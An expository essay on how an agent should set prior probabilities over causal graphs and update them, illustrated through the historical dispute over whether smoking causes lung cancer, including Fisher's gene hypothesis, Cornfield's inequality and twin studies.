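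Background information about people can also narrow the limits. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) cites a study of 192 breast cancer patients that estimated limits on the share of people for whom the outcome would occur with the treatment but not without it. The upper limit was 0.237 for all patients together, and fell to 0.168 when the researchers worked out limits within subgroups and averaged them. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) gets tighter limits from incomplete knowledge of the graph. These methods usually still leave a range of possible values.

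An agent can still spread its credence over the mechanisms within that range. With equal credence in the first two columns of the table, it should assign a probability of 0.76 that a smoker with cancer would have escaped it if they had not smoked. If the two trial rates are the only relevant evidence, the figure will still be 0.76 after a trial of any size, because the agent's prior alone determines how it divides its credence between the two mechanisms.

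## Where do the starting probabilities come from?

The agent in the running example began with credence 0.6 in the direct hypothesis. A real agent would need some reason to start there instead of at 0.2 or 0.9.

For many questions, a poor starting probability has little lasting effect. The sample of 1,000 people gave a Bayes factor of about 236,000 for an arrow between smoking and cancer, so agents that started with credences of 0.1 and 0.9 in the arrow would both end above 0.9999. But if the two agents start with credences of 0.1 and 0.9 in the direct hypothesis, and the gene hypothesis is the only alternative, no amount of observation will bring their credences any closer together if nobody measures the gene.

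The same is true of any Markov equivalent graphs that the agent scores equally. Scutari, Sato and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causal Energy Prior for Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs* that if an agent's favourite graph is wrong but equivalent to the true one, the agent will prefer the wrong graph at every sample size. By contrast, when Lungu and colleagues gave every graph the same prior probability, this did no lasting harm, because in their model observation could identify every arrow's direction.

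Two equivalent graphs that start with equal probability can still end up with unequal probabilities, because the priors over their parameters also affect the result. For two linear Gaussian variables, *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* proves that the odds between the two directions settle at a constant that depends on those priors. Similarly, the uniform priors on smoking and cancer rates favoured cancer as the cause by about two to one.

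Zinage (2026), in *SVI-DAG*, tested how much the prior matters with 1,000 simulated observations of two variables, the first of which caused the second. When the relationship was linear and Gaussian, so that observational data couldn't reveal its direction, a prior strongly favouring the wrong direction left 84.7% of the posterior on that direction, and an equally strong prior for the right direction left 83.2% on the right one. When the relationship was curved, which made the direction identifiable, the wrong prior led to 86.4% of the posterior going to the graph with no arrow, which was also wrong. Zinage's method only approximates the posterior, which may partly explain this last result, because exact updating on 1,000 observations would normally overcome a prior of 99 to 1 if the relationship were at all strong.

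### Two ways to be indifferent

An agent with no relevant knowledge might give every possibility the same probability, but it has to decide what to count as a possibility. Two variables, such as smoking (S) and cancer (C), allow three graphs: S → C, C → S and no arrow. If each graph gets probability 1/3, the agent starts with credence 2/3 that smoking and cancer are dependent. But the two graphs with an arrow are equivalent, so there are only two equivalence classes. If each class gets probability 1/2, the credence in dependence is 1/2.

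The table of ten smokers and ten non-smokers gave a Bayes factor of about 5.4 for an arrow in either direction. The two starting points lead to different conclusions:

- Equal graphs: the odds of dependence go from 2 to 10.8, so the credence rises to about 0.92.
- Equal classes: the odds go from 1 to 5.4, so the credence rises to about 0.84.

More data would make this difference negligible, but the ambiguity also affects questions that data can't settle. If the agent adds an unmeasured gene as a fourth possibility and gives all four the same probability, its credence in dependence starts at 3/4. Its credence that smoking causes cancer falls from 1/3 to 1/4, even though it has learned nothing about smoking.

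Three variables allow 25 graphs, which fall into 11 classes of different sizes. The class containing exercise → mood → sleep has three graphs, while the graph in which rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn is alone in its class. An agent that gives every graph the same probability therefore makes the first class three times as probable as the second. An agent that gives every class the same probability makes them equal. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) describes a similar choice. A prior based only on which variables are linked, regardless of direction, still favours classes with more graphs. An agent that cares about classes can put its prior on them directly, but the probabilities are then harder to compute.

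### Fewer arrows, or a probability for each

Counting graphs has a further drawback. *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (2025) notes that a uniform prior over graphs puts almost all its probability on graphs with many arrows, because there are so many more of them. The usual remedy is to make each extra arrow cost something:

P(graph) ∝ c^(−number of arrows)

Setting c = 1 gives the uniform prior. The sparse prior in that paper sets c to the number of variables. With three variables, the priors divide their probability as follows:

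| Arrows in the graph | Number of graphs | Number of classes | Equal graphs | Equal classes | Sparse prior, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The sparse prior is reasonable if most variables have few direct causes. If the agent expects roughly μ direct causes per variable, it can divide c by μ. But the prior depends only on the number of arrows, and equivalent graphs have the same number. It therefore gives S → C and C → S the same probability, even if the agent has good reason to think one of them absurd.

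An agent with opinions about particular arrows can give each pair of variables its own probabilities for the three possible states: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or none. It multiplies these together, discards any graph with a cycle, and rescales the rest:

P(graph) ∝ ∏ P(state of each pair)

Discarding graphs with cycles slightly changes the agent's starting probabilities. If the agent thinks all three states are equally likely for every pair of three variables, discarding these graphs lowers each pair's probability of being linked from 0.67 to 0.64.

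A more serious problem is that the product treats the arrows as independent. In the running example, the agent has credence 0.6 in S → C and 0.4 in each of the gene's two arrows. Multiplying would give the direct hypothesis 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 and the gene hypothesis 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. The remaining 0.72 would go to six graphs that the agent has ruled out, such as one where the gene causes smoking and nothing causes cancer. The agent actually believes that the gene's arrows are either both present or both absent, and no set of separate arrow probabilities can represent that.

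Zinage makes each arrow's probability uncertain as well. If the agent's best guess for an arrow is p, the arrow's probability follows a beta distribution (a standard family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters νp + 1 and ν(1 − p) + 1. The value of ν grows as p moves away from 0.5, so firmer opinions get narrower curves. But in a single graph an arrow is either present or absent, so its prior probability depends only on the curve's average. With the constants Zinage uses to illustrate the prior, a best guess of 0.99 gives an average of about 0.98.

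### Background theories

People rarely assess arrows one at a time without any general idea of how the things involved work. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Theory-Based Causal Induction*, propose that prior probabilities over causal structures come from more abstract theories, which have three parts. A theory specifies what kinds of thing exist, which kinds can plausibly cause which, and what form the relationships take, such as whether a cause raises or lowers the chance of its effect. If the agent is unsure of the theory too, its prior over graphs is an average:

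P(graph) = Σ P(graph | theory) × P(theory)

The main example is Edmond Halley, who noticed in 1695 that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had taken very similar paths about 76 years apart. Newton's physics allowed two kinds of explanation: three comets on separate parabolic orbits, or one comet on an ellipse. Three sightings were enough for Halley to choose the single comet and predict its return in 1758, because Newton's theory had already narrowed the possibilities to a few.

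Biology shortens the list for smoking in the same way. If nothing a person does changes the genes they were born with, no arrow can point into G, and only 12 of the 25 graphs remain. If cancer also can't cause people to have started smoking decades earlier, eight remain. Five of those eight could produce a correlation between smoking and cancer, and smoking causes cancer in four of the five. An agent that gave the eight equal probability, and found that the five predicted the data equally well, would have credence 0.8 that smoking causes cancer. But equal probabilities are no less arbitrary for eight graphs than for 25, so the agent still has to judge how plausible each remaining graph is.

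Experiments support the idea that people use background knowledge to judge which causal links are likely. In a study by Thomas Shultz, described by Griffiths and Tenenbaum, young children thought a lamp was more likely than a fan to make a spot of light, and a fan more likely than a tuning fork to blow out a candle. According to Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2010), people who see only correlations and lack strong background knowledge often learn little even from large amounts of data, while adults and children can infer a causal connection from one or a few events of the right kind.

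However, Griffiths and Tenenbaum accept that someone who reasons perfectly well from the wrong theory may hold false beliefs about a new system even after extensive experience. If the theory gives the true graph probability zero, no evidence can raise it. An agent can protect itself by giving some probability to rival theories. It can also learn from other systems which theories tend to work, and Kemp and colleagues consider it almost certain that people learn some of their causal constraints.

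### Asking experts and databases

An agent without a theory can use an expert's judgement. Asking the expert about every possible link soon becomes impractical, because 50 variables form 1,225 pairs. The answers may also contain cycles. And if the expert's opinion came from the same data the agent is about to use, the agent will count that evidence twice.

In genetics, databases of published findings can partly replace the expert. Scutari and colleagues mention searching the literature with language models as a less reliable way to fill the gaps. Their own method starts with a reference graph assembled from such sources, and gives other graphs less probability the further they are from it:

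P(graph) ∝ exp(−β × distance)

The distance is a weighted average of two measures. The first is the number of pairs of variables that the two graphs link differently, divided by the number of arrows in the reference graph. The second treats the reference graph as true. It is the share of cause-and-effect questions for which the new graph would lead someone to use the wrong variables when estimating an effect from observational data. It matters because a single missing arrow can make many predictions about interventions wrong.

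Suppose the reference graph is S → C (smoking causes cancer), the two measures have equal weight, and β = 2. The distance is 0.75 for the graph with no arrow and 1 for C → S, so the prior probabilities are about 0.74 for S → C, 0.16 for no arrow and 0.10 for C → S. A Bayes factor of more than about 4.5 against the arrow would make "no arrow" more probable than the reference graph. But if the data establish that smoking and cancer are dependent, S → C will keep its odds of 7.4 to 1 over C → S however much more data arrives, provided the agent scores the two directions equally.

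Scutari and colleagues tested how much errors in the reference graph matter, using data simulated from four networks with 44 to 107 variables. They compared their prior with a weak one that controls only how many arrows to expect. At one fairly strong setting, the graphs found with a perfect reference graph had about 11% as many wrongly linked pairs as those found with the weak prior. The figure rose to 26%, 38% and 62% when they altered a number of arrows equal to 10%, 20% and 50% of the total. Even a poor reference graph helped on average. But at the strongest setting, with half the arrows altered, their prior led to 36% to 53% more errors than the weak one on one of the four networks when samples were larger. The alterations were random, whereas experts in the same field may all make the same mistake, so real reference graphs could help less than these did.

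Scutari and colleagues also applied the method to 50 genes in 3,087 kidney cells. The reference graph had 69 arrows. The graph they learned without it linked only five of the same pairs of genes, and only two of those in the same direction. When they used the reference graph, the learned graph contained all 69 arrows at three of the four strengths they tried and 68 at the fourth. They acknowledge that such agreement isn't independent evidence that the arrows are right.

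### Must the credences be exact?

None of these methods gives an agent much reason to hold a credence of exactly 0.6. The agent could instead hold a set of credences and update each one separately. If it can't choose between counting classes and counting graphs, its credences that smoking and cancer are dependent could be 1/2 and 2/3. Updating on the small table would change these to 0.84 and 0.92.

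When observation can't settle a question, the set of credences stays as wide as it began. Suppose the agent's credence in the direct hypothesis is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. It then predicts a cancer risk between 0.146 and 0.194 for someone forced to smoke, no matter how many people it observes. The randomised trial with a Bayes factor of 22 would narrow the credence to between 0.71 and 0.995. However, if the agent began with every credence strictly between 0 and 1, no finite amount of evidence of this kind would narrow the range. To learn, the agent must exclude credences near 0 and 1, and where it sets the limits is another choice of prior.

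Zhang and colleagues use sets for a different reason. In the two-towns example, averaging made the agent's credences correlate smoking with the gene. If the agent instead keeps one probability function for each town, smoking and the gene are independent in both, so each function satisfies the Markov condition for the graph the agent believes in. Zhang and colleagues don't require the set to include averages of its members, which would bring the correlation back. They also develop a theory of rational choice for agents with such credences. Blackwell (2023), in *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles*, also drops the usual assumption that an agent's credences are exact.

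Defenders of exact credences can reply that a set may discard information. The agent in the example thought the two towns equally likely, and a bare set of two functions doesn't record this. Zhang and colleagues agree that ignoring such a probability would be unreasonable. So sets are most useful when the agent has no probabilities for their members.

David Kinney objects that sets of probabilities make a network hard to interpret causally. In *Imprecise Bayesian networks as causal models*, he distinguishes two meanings of independence. Two variables are strongly independent if they are independent according to every probability function in the set. They are epistemically independent if learning the value of either one never moves the probability of the other outside the range it already had.

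Kinney's example has three urns, each holding 100 red and white balls. The first contains 50 to 80 red balls, and the other two contain 30 to 70 each. The colour of a ball drawn from the first urn determines which of the other two the next ball comes from. Suppose the urns actually contain 68, 69 and 37 red balls. The first colour then affects the second, since the chance of a second red ball is 0.69 after a red one and 0.37 after a white one. Yet both figures lie within the original range of 0.30 to 0.70, and learning the second colour also leaves the probability that the first ball was red within its range of 0.50 to 0.80.

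An agent that draws an arrow unless two variables are strongly independent may include an arrow that some probability functions in its set don't support. If it uses epistemic independence instead, it may leave out an arrow that some of them require. Neither rule guarantees what Kinney wants, which is a causal network that is acceptable on every function in the set, with no missing or unnecessary arrows. Requiring the network to be acceptable on only one function would be far too lenient, because a network whose probabilities could be anything between 0 and 1 would pass. Kinney argues that any compromise involves deciding whether a false arrow is worse than a missing one, and that this is a practical or ethical judgement rather than a purely epistemic one.

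The obvious reply is to stop attaching one graph to the whole set. An agent unsure about the urns could hold a set of causal models, some with an arrow from the first colour to the second and others without, each satisfying the ordinary conditions for its own graph. Kinney could answer that this is a collection of causal hypotheses, not a single imprecise model, and that it doesn't tell the agent which arrows to accept. But an agent uncertain about structure seems to be in that position, and his argument gives it little reason to make its credences exact.

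### Pooling several people's judgements

The starting probabilities might also come from a group. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, imagine an aid agency that asks experts about the risk of famine. Two experts agree that drought and political instability are causally and probabilistically independent, but disagree about how likely each is. Suppose the first expert gives drought a probability of 0.5 and instability 0.6, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.2. If the agency averages the experts' probabilities, it gets 0.3 for drought, 0.4 for instability, and (0.30 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.16 for both together. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The agency would therefore treat drought as evidence of instability, even though both experts consider them independent.

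Equal-weight averaging preserves the independence only if the experts agree about at least one of the two probabilities. Geometric averaging, the main alternative, can also fail to preserve it. Christian Genest and Carl Wagner proved these results in 1984 and concluded that demanding that pooling preserve independence is unreasonable. Bradley and colleagues reply that pooling should at least preserve independences that rest on a shared causal judgement, so they propose pooling the graphs first and then the probabilities.

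Pooling the graphs by majority vote can produce a cycle. Suppose three experts agree that rainfall affects crops but disagree about the rest:

- Expert 1: crops → famine → conflict
- Expert 2: famine → conflict → crops
- Expert 3: conflict → crops → famine

Each of the arrows crops → famine, famine → conflict and conflict → crops has two votes out of three, so the majority accepts all of them and the result isn't a causal graph at all. Bradley and colleagues prove that the problem is general. With three or more variables, no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

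- It works for any combination of acyclic graphs that the experts might hold.
- It always produces an acyclic graph.
- It decides each arrow only from the experts' views about that arrow, and treats "yes" and "no" alike.
- It doesn't simply copy one fixed expert.

The theorem belongs to the same family as Kenneth Arrow's result that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

If the experts agree on the time order of the variables and that causes come before effects, a vote can't produce a cycle. Otherwise, the agency has to accept some drawback to rule out cycles. It could require a larger majority for each arrow, but then few arrows may survive. With m variables, a cycle is impossible if every accepted arrow is supported by more than (m − 1)/m of the experts, so with four variables and 20 experts each arrow needs at least 16 votes. The agency could instead vote on the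 arrows one at a time and reject any that would complete a cycle, but whoever sets the voting order could influence the result. Or it could choose the acyclic graph that disagrees least with the experts' graphs overall, though there may be a tie.

Voting on each arrow separately can also drop a belief that all the experts share. If they all think one variable affects another, but each names a different intermediate step, no single arrow has much support and the pooled graph may show no connection between the two variables.

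Once there is an agreed graph, the agency pools the experts' probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. It can give the climatologist more weight on rainfall and the political scientist more weight on conflict. In one version of the famine example with yes-or-no variables, each expert supplies nine numbers instead of fifteen. But an expert who rejects the agreed graph may not know how to answer the agency's questions. If the graph has an arrow from crops to conflict that the expert rejects, the question "how likely is conflict if crops fail?" could be about observing a failure, causing one, or supposing that the agreed graph is correct. Bradley and colleagues leave open how to handle the last reading.

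The impossibility theorem applies to yes-or-no judgements about arrows. A group can avoid the cycle by averaging the experts' credences over whole graphs, which gives each of the three experts' graphs a probability of 1/3. Each disputed arrow then has a probability of 2/3, but the probability that all three are present is zero, because no expert's graph has a cycle. Any independence implied by all the experts' graphs still holds within each graph after averaging, though it may not hold in the averaged probabilities of worlds.

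Averaging whole graphs has its own drawbacks. Each expert's weight is the same on every topic, which Bradley and colleagues regard as a weakness of ordinary averaging. The result can also depend on when the group pools its opinions. Suppose two experts have credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in the direct hypothesis, and then see the trial with a Bayes factor of 22. If they average first and then update, they reach 0.96. If they update first, they reach 0.995 and 0.71, which average to 0.85. To get the same answer both ways, the group must also adjust the experts' weights according to how well each predicted the trial's result.

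## How did evidence settle the real dispute about smoking?

The association that started the real dispute was much stronger than the one in the running example. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared people with and without lung cancer. They found that smoking was associated with about nine times the risk, even after adjusting for many other differences between the groups, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The American Cancer Society then followed 187,783 men for 44 months. In that study, lung cancer killed 12.8 per 100,000 non-smokers a year and 127.2 per 100,000 cigarette smokers, according to Abraham Lilienfeld in *The Case Against the Cigarette*.

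Nobody had assigned these men to smoke or abstain, so a common cause could in principle explain the difference. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who pioneered randomised experiments, thought his colleagues had dismissed this possibility too quickly.

### Fisher's genotype

Fisher (1957) proposed two alternatives to the claim that smoking causes cancer (S → C) in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, a pair of letters to a medical journal. The early stages of cancer might make people want to smoke (C → S), or a person's genes might influence both smoking and cancer (S ← G → C). It was plausible that genes influence cancer, because strains of mice differ in the cancers they get, and people with the gene for blood group A get more stomach cancer. Genetic influence on smoking still needed evidence.

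Fisher looked for it in twins. One-egg twins have the same genotype, while two-egg twins are no more alike genetically than other siblings. If genes influence smoking, one-egg twins should have more similar smoking habits. Fisher (1958), in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, reported on male twins in Germany, and Fisher (1958), in *Cancer and Smoking*, added pairs from the London psychiatrist Eliot Slater, most of them female:

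| Twin pairs | Alike or nearly alike | Different | Share different |
|---|---|---|---|
| German men, one-egg | 39 | 12 | 24% |
| German men, two-egg | 15 | 16 | 52% |
| Slater's female pairs, one-egg | 44 | 9 | 17% |
| Slater's female pairs, two-egg | 9 | 9 | 50% |

With uniform priors, the German figures give a Bayes factor of about 7 for the view that smoking habits differ within one-egg pairs at a different rate than within two-egg pairs. A writer in *New Scientist* objected that one-egg twins might copy each other more. But 27 of Slater's one-egg pairs had been separated at birth or soon after, and 4 of those differed in their smoking, compared with 5 of the 26 pairs who grew up together.

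This is good evidence for an arrow from genes to smoking. Fisher also needed an arrow from the same genes to lung cancer, but he had no data on that. He wrote only that groups with different genotypes would be expected to differ in their cancer rates. The twin data also can't show whether smoking causes cancer, since a gene can make people smoke whether or not smoking then harms them.

Fisher also pointed out that lung cancer patients reported inhaling less often than other smokers did. This is surprising if smoke causes the disease, but it is also surprising if a gene causes it, unless people whose genes incline them to inhale also happen to be less prone to cancer. So the finding should lower an agent's credence in the direct hypothesis less than it first appears to.

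### How strong would the gene have to be?

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), approached the gene hypothesis by asking what it would require. Let f₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and f₀ the share of non-smokers who do. Carriers get cancer with probability p, and everyone else with a lower probability q. If smoking has no effect, the relative risk, meaning smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk, is:

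r = [f₁p + (1 − f₁)q] / [f₀p + (1 − f₀)q]

For r to be above 1, f₁ must be larger than f₀. The claim is that f₁/f₀ must also be at least r. This is the same as saying that f₀ times the top of the fraction is no larger than f₁ times the bottom:

f₀f₁p + f₀(1 − f₁)q ≤ f₁f₀p + f₁(1 − f₀)q

The first term is the same on both sides and cancels. In what remains, f₀ is smaller than f₁, and 1 − f₁ is smaller than 1 − f₀, so the left side can't be the larger one. Therefore:

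f₁/f₀ ≥ r

A common cause that explains the whole of a relative risk r must be at least r times as frequent in smokers as in non-smokers. If the risk of disease is p in people with the common cause and q in people without it, smokers' risk can't exceed p and non-smokers' risk can't be below q, so p/q must also be at least r.

In the running example, smokers have 0.20/0.08 = 2.5 times the risk of non-smokers. The gene is four times as common in smokers as in non-smokers (0.8 against 0.2) and multiplies the risk by six (0.24 against 0.04), so it passes both tests. The same gene could not explain a ninefold risk. A gene that did would have to be at least nine times as common in smokers, so at most one non-smoker in nine could carry it.

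Just meeting the limits is not enough. If the gene were exactly nine times as frequent in smokers, it could explain a ninefold risk only if non-carriers never got lung cancer. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) gives a stricter condition that combines the two ratios. Writing a for f₁/f₀ and k for p/q, the largest relative risk that the common cause can produce is:

ak / (a + k − 1)

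This is the value of r when every smoker carries the gene. If a and k are equal, each must be about 17.5 to produce a ninefold risk. The gene in the running example could produce a relative risk of at most 24/9, or about 2.7. If that gene existed and smokers had a ninefold risk, smoking itself would still have to multiply the risk by at least 9 ÷ (24/9), or about 3.4.

A real genotype can have more than two forms. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) applies a version of the test to a gene with three forms, using a relative risk of 10.7 from the American study. It divides the odds of smoking among people with the form most prone to smoking by the odds among people with the form least prone to it, and calculates a similar ratio for the risk of lung cancer. Both ratios must be at least 10.7, and the larger must be at least 40.8.

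This doesn't refute the gene hypothesis, but it shows that only a small part of its parameter space can produce such a high relative risk. If an agent considered f₁ and f₀ independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, it would give probability 0.20 to a ratio f₁/f₀ of at least 2.5, but only 0.056 to a ratio of at least 9. Averaging over the parameters therefore makes a ninefold risk improbable on the gene hypothesis. The direct hypothesis doesn't guarantee a ninefold risk either, so the Bayes factor also depends on the probability the agent had given to smoking having such a large effect.

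Fisher's own twin data provide a rough check. Suppose that half of people smoke, that 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers carry the gene, and that carriers have 17 times the risk of non-carriers. Smokers would then have exactly nine times the risk of non-smokers. Carriers would smoke with probability 0.95 and non-carriers with probability 0.05, so at most about 9.5% of identical twin pairs would differ in whether they smoked, and fewer if their upbringing also made them alike. In Fisher's two samples, 17% and 24% of pairs differed, though the samples were small and the German one counted a cigar smoker and a cigarette smoker as different.

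Weaker associations are easier for a common cause to explain. In the American study, smokers had 1.7 times the risk of dying from coronary artery disease. Ding and VanderWeele cite a survey by Lilienfeld that found bad temper 2.6 times as common in smokers, so bad temper passes Cornfield's first test for heart disease, though it would easily fail for lung cancer.

### Trends, doses and people who stopped

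Trends over time may have changed more minds than the inequality did. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016) argues that researchers in the 1950s rejected Fisher's hypothesis because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, after smoking had spread, and a population's genes don't change that quickly.

Fisher replied that the gene was never meant to explain the trend. Genes could explain why smokers get more cancer than non-smokers, while something else explained why everyone's rate was rising. Other researchers had blamed exhaust fumes and industrial vapours for the rise. Fisher also pointed out that lung cancer was increasing faster in men, although smoking had recently grown mostly among women. Here he overlooked the delay between starting to smoke and getting cancer, and women's rates did rise steeply in later decades. His main reply is logically sound,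 but the direct hypothesis explains both the trend and the difference between smokers and non-smokers with one arrow. A defender of the gene hypothesis needs both a gene strong enough to pass Cornfield's test and a separate cause of the trend, and an agent has to multiply the probabilities of the two.

Smokers' risk also rose with the amount they smoked. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, reports that Cornfield and colleagues put the relative risk at about 60 for heavy smokers. Fisher dismissed such findings as "only reiteration of the main association to be explained". A gene that makes people smoke could also make them smoke more, so a rising risk doesn't require an arrow from smoking to cancer. But a relative risk of 60 makes Cornfield's test harder to pass, because the gene would have to be at least 60 times as frequent in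 heavy smokers as in non-smokers. At most 1.7% of non-smokers could then carry it.

Fisher made the same reply about people who had stopped smoking. Modern figures come from *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking* (2017), in which Hjelmborg, Korhonen and colleagues followed 115,407 Nordic twins for a median of 28.5 years. The risk of a lung cancer diagnosis before age 80 was 0.6% for people who had never smoked, 2.0% for those who had stopped before the study began and 5.7% for those still smoking then. People who stop have usually smoked for fewer years, so the direct hypothesis predicts this order. But the smokers decided for themselves whether to stop, so a gene that made smoking harder to give up and also caused cancer would produce the same order.

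Another critic, Joseph Berkson, suggested that the non-smokers who entered the studies might have been unusually healthy. Cornfield and colleagues answered that such a difference should fade as a study goes on, but the association between smoking and lung cancer grew stronger. Here the two explanations predicted different trends, so the data could favour one of them.

Zwahlen reads the whole 1959 review as an informal series of Bayes factors, in which each kind of evidence is more probable if smoking causes cancer than if it doesn't. If the pieces of evidence were independent, an agent could multiply these factors. Fisher's complaint about reiteration amounts to denying that they are independent. If an agent supposes that a gene governs how much people smoke and whether they stop, the findings on dose and stopping are no longer surprising, so each adds less than it would on its own.

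In 1964 a committee convened by the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. No trial had randomly assigned people to decades of smoking, so the committee had to rely on many imperfect studies taken together. Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006), in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, compared how that committee and a later one judged several cancers. The strength of an association and its coherence with biology and other findings seemed to matter most.

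### Twins of whom only one smoked

Twins also allow a much more direct test of Fisher's hypothesis, because one-egg twins have the same genotype even when only one of them smokes. On the gene hypothesis, smoking and cancer are independent given the genotype, so if one twin in such a pair gets lung cancer, the smoker and the non-smoker are equally likely to be the one affected. If smoking multiplies the risk by nine, the smoker will be the one affected about nine times in ten. Researchers can compare these predictions without knowing which gene is supposed to be responsible.

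The first results gave Fisher's side some support. Kaprio and Koskenvuo (1990), in *Cigarette Smoking As a Cause of Lung Cancer and Coronary Heart Disease*, report that a Danish study of 1,584 twin pairs found no overall difference in mortality, and that early Swedish reports found little difference. They suggest that the studies had too few pairs and that the smokers smoked too little. In the Swedish pairs of identical male twins, the smokers averaged 7.3 cigarettes a day, half as many as their Finnish counterparts. After 21 years, the smoker had died first in 35 of these Swedish pairs and the non-smoker in 22.

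Kaprio and Koskenvuo combined the Finnish and Swedish identical twin pairs and found six lung cancer deaths among the smokers and none among their twins. Under the gene hypothesis, the probability that all six deaths would be among the smokers is 1/64. If smoking multiplies the risk by nine, the probability is 0.9⁶, or 0.53, so the Bayes factor is about 34 in favor of the direct hypothesis. This evidence would raise an agent's credence in the direct hypothesis from 0.6 to 0.98.

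The Finnish twins also provide evidence about stopping. Among identical pairs where one man still smoked, the smoker died first in 13 pairs and the non-smoker in one. Where one man had already stopped, the former smoker died first in 9 pairs and the non-smoker in 16. A gene that both brothers share can't explain why one dies sooner, but these are deaths from all causes, and former smokers can differ from current smokers in other ways, such as how much they had smoked.

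The Nordic study had many more cases. It included 3,274 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had ever smoked. In 40 of these pairs one twin developed lung cancer, and in 35 of them it was the smoker. With a uniform prior over the smoker's share of the cases, this gives a Bayes factor of about 41,000 against an even split. Allowing for when the cancers occurred, Hjelmborg and colleagues estimate that the smokers' rate of lung cancer was 5.4 times that of their non-smoking twins, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 14.0.

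The ratio was almost the same, 5.0, in two-egg pairs. If genes produced most of the association, it should have been much weaker in one-egg pairs, who have the same genes. The interval is too wide to rule out a modest genetic contribution.

Even in twins, whatever led only one of them to smoke might also affect the risk of cancer. Kaprio and Koskenvuo found that, among the male one-egg pairs, the smokers drank four or five more drinks a month and exercised less, but the twins had similar personalities, education and occupations. Cornfield's inequality applies here too, so to explain a ratio of 5.4, the remaining common cause would have to be at least 5.4 times as frequent among the smoking twins as among the nonsmoking twins.

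Few scientists still needed convincing when these results appeared, but tobacco companies took longer to concede the point. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (2020) quotes British American Tobacco telling the US Congress in 2003 that the mechanism by which smoking might cause disease had not been scientifically established.

### A gene linked with both

In 2008, fifty years after Fisher's letters on twins, three teams of geneticists found a region of chromosome 15 where common variants went with a higher risk of lung cancer. The first study listed in *Bridging the clinical gaps* compared 1,154 people with lung cancer to 1,137 without it, then confirmed the result in two further groups. The region contains genes for receptors that respond to nicotine. In a later analysis of 38,617 smokers, one variant went with heavier smoking, with an odds ratio of 1.33. (An odds ratio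 compares the odds of an outcome, its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't occur, between two groups.)

This looks like the gene that Fisher predicted. But a gene can correlate with both smoking and cancer in two different ways:

- Fisher's structure: S ← G → C. The gene affects cancer without any help from smoking.
- A chain: G → S → C. The gene makes people smoke more, and smoking gives them cancer.

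Data on non-smokers can help tell these structures apart. On Fisher's structure, carriers should have a higher risk even if they never smoke, while on the chain, the gene should make no difference to them. Hjelmborg and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 14,900 people with lung cancer and 29,485 without it, and a Norwegian study of about 56,000 people. Neither found that the main variant raised the risk for non-smokers.

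That favours the chain, which contains the arrow from smoking to cancer that Fisher doubted. A gene that affects cancer only through smoking works like the campaign in randomly chosen towns, which pushed some people away from smoking. Inheritance pushes some people slightly towards smoking more, and those people get cancer more often. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's because the gene might affect cancer in some other way, such as by making smokers' lungs more vulnerable to smoke. In that case smoking would still be doing harm, because the gene would have no effect on cancer without it.

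Geneticists disagree about how much of the variants' effect on lung cancer risk comes from making people smoke more. Wang, Broderick and colleagues (2011), in *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk*, studied 4,343 people with lung cancer and 1,479 without it. Two variants had odds ratios for lung cancer of 1.44 and 1.35, and each copy was associated with smoking about one extra cigarette a day. Wang and colleagues argue that this small difference in smoking is enough to explain the higher risk.

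*Role of Nicotine Dependence on the Relationship between Variants in the Nicotinic Receptor Genes and Risk of Lung Adenocarcinoma* (2014) reaches a much lower figure, attributing only about 15% of the association to nicotine dependence. It compared 661 people who had one type of lung cancer with 1,347 who did not, all of whom had smoked. But nicotine dependence and the number of cigarettes people report are both imperfect measures of how much smoke reaches the lungs. If two people with the same dependence score inhale different amounts, part of the gene's effect through smoking will look like a direct effect. Blood levels of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, track the variants more closely than reported cigarettes do. The increase in cotinine per copy of a variant implies an odds ratio for lung cancer of about 1.31, which would account for most or all of the observed effect.

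The dispute about the remainder has little bearing on the ninefold risk. If we treat the odds ratios of 1.33 for heavy smoking and 1.44 for cancer as the two ratios in the combined bound, a common cause that strong could produce a relative risk of at most about 1.08.

### When both explanations are partly true

Fisher was right that genes influence both smoking and lung cancer. Variants in other regions, on chromosomes 5 and 6, raise the risk of lung cancer in non-smokers as well. In the Nordic study, genetic differences accounted for an estimated 37% of the variation in susceptibility to lung cancer among twin pairs who had both smoked, although a model that also allowed for shared upbringing gave 28%, with an interval from 0 to 66%. Earlier twin studies had found a smaller genetic influence. *Systematic review of the relationship between family history and lung cancer risk* describes one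 of almost 16,000 pairs of American veterans, in which lung cancer was no more likely to kill both twins in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs. Hjelmborg and colleagues cite an estimate that genes affecting smoking behaviour account for 24% of the heritability of lung cancer.

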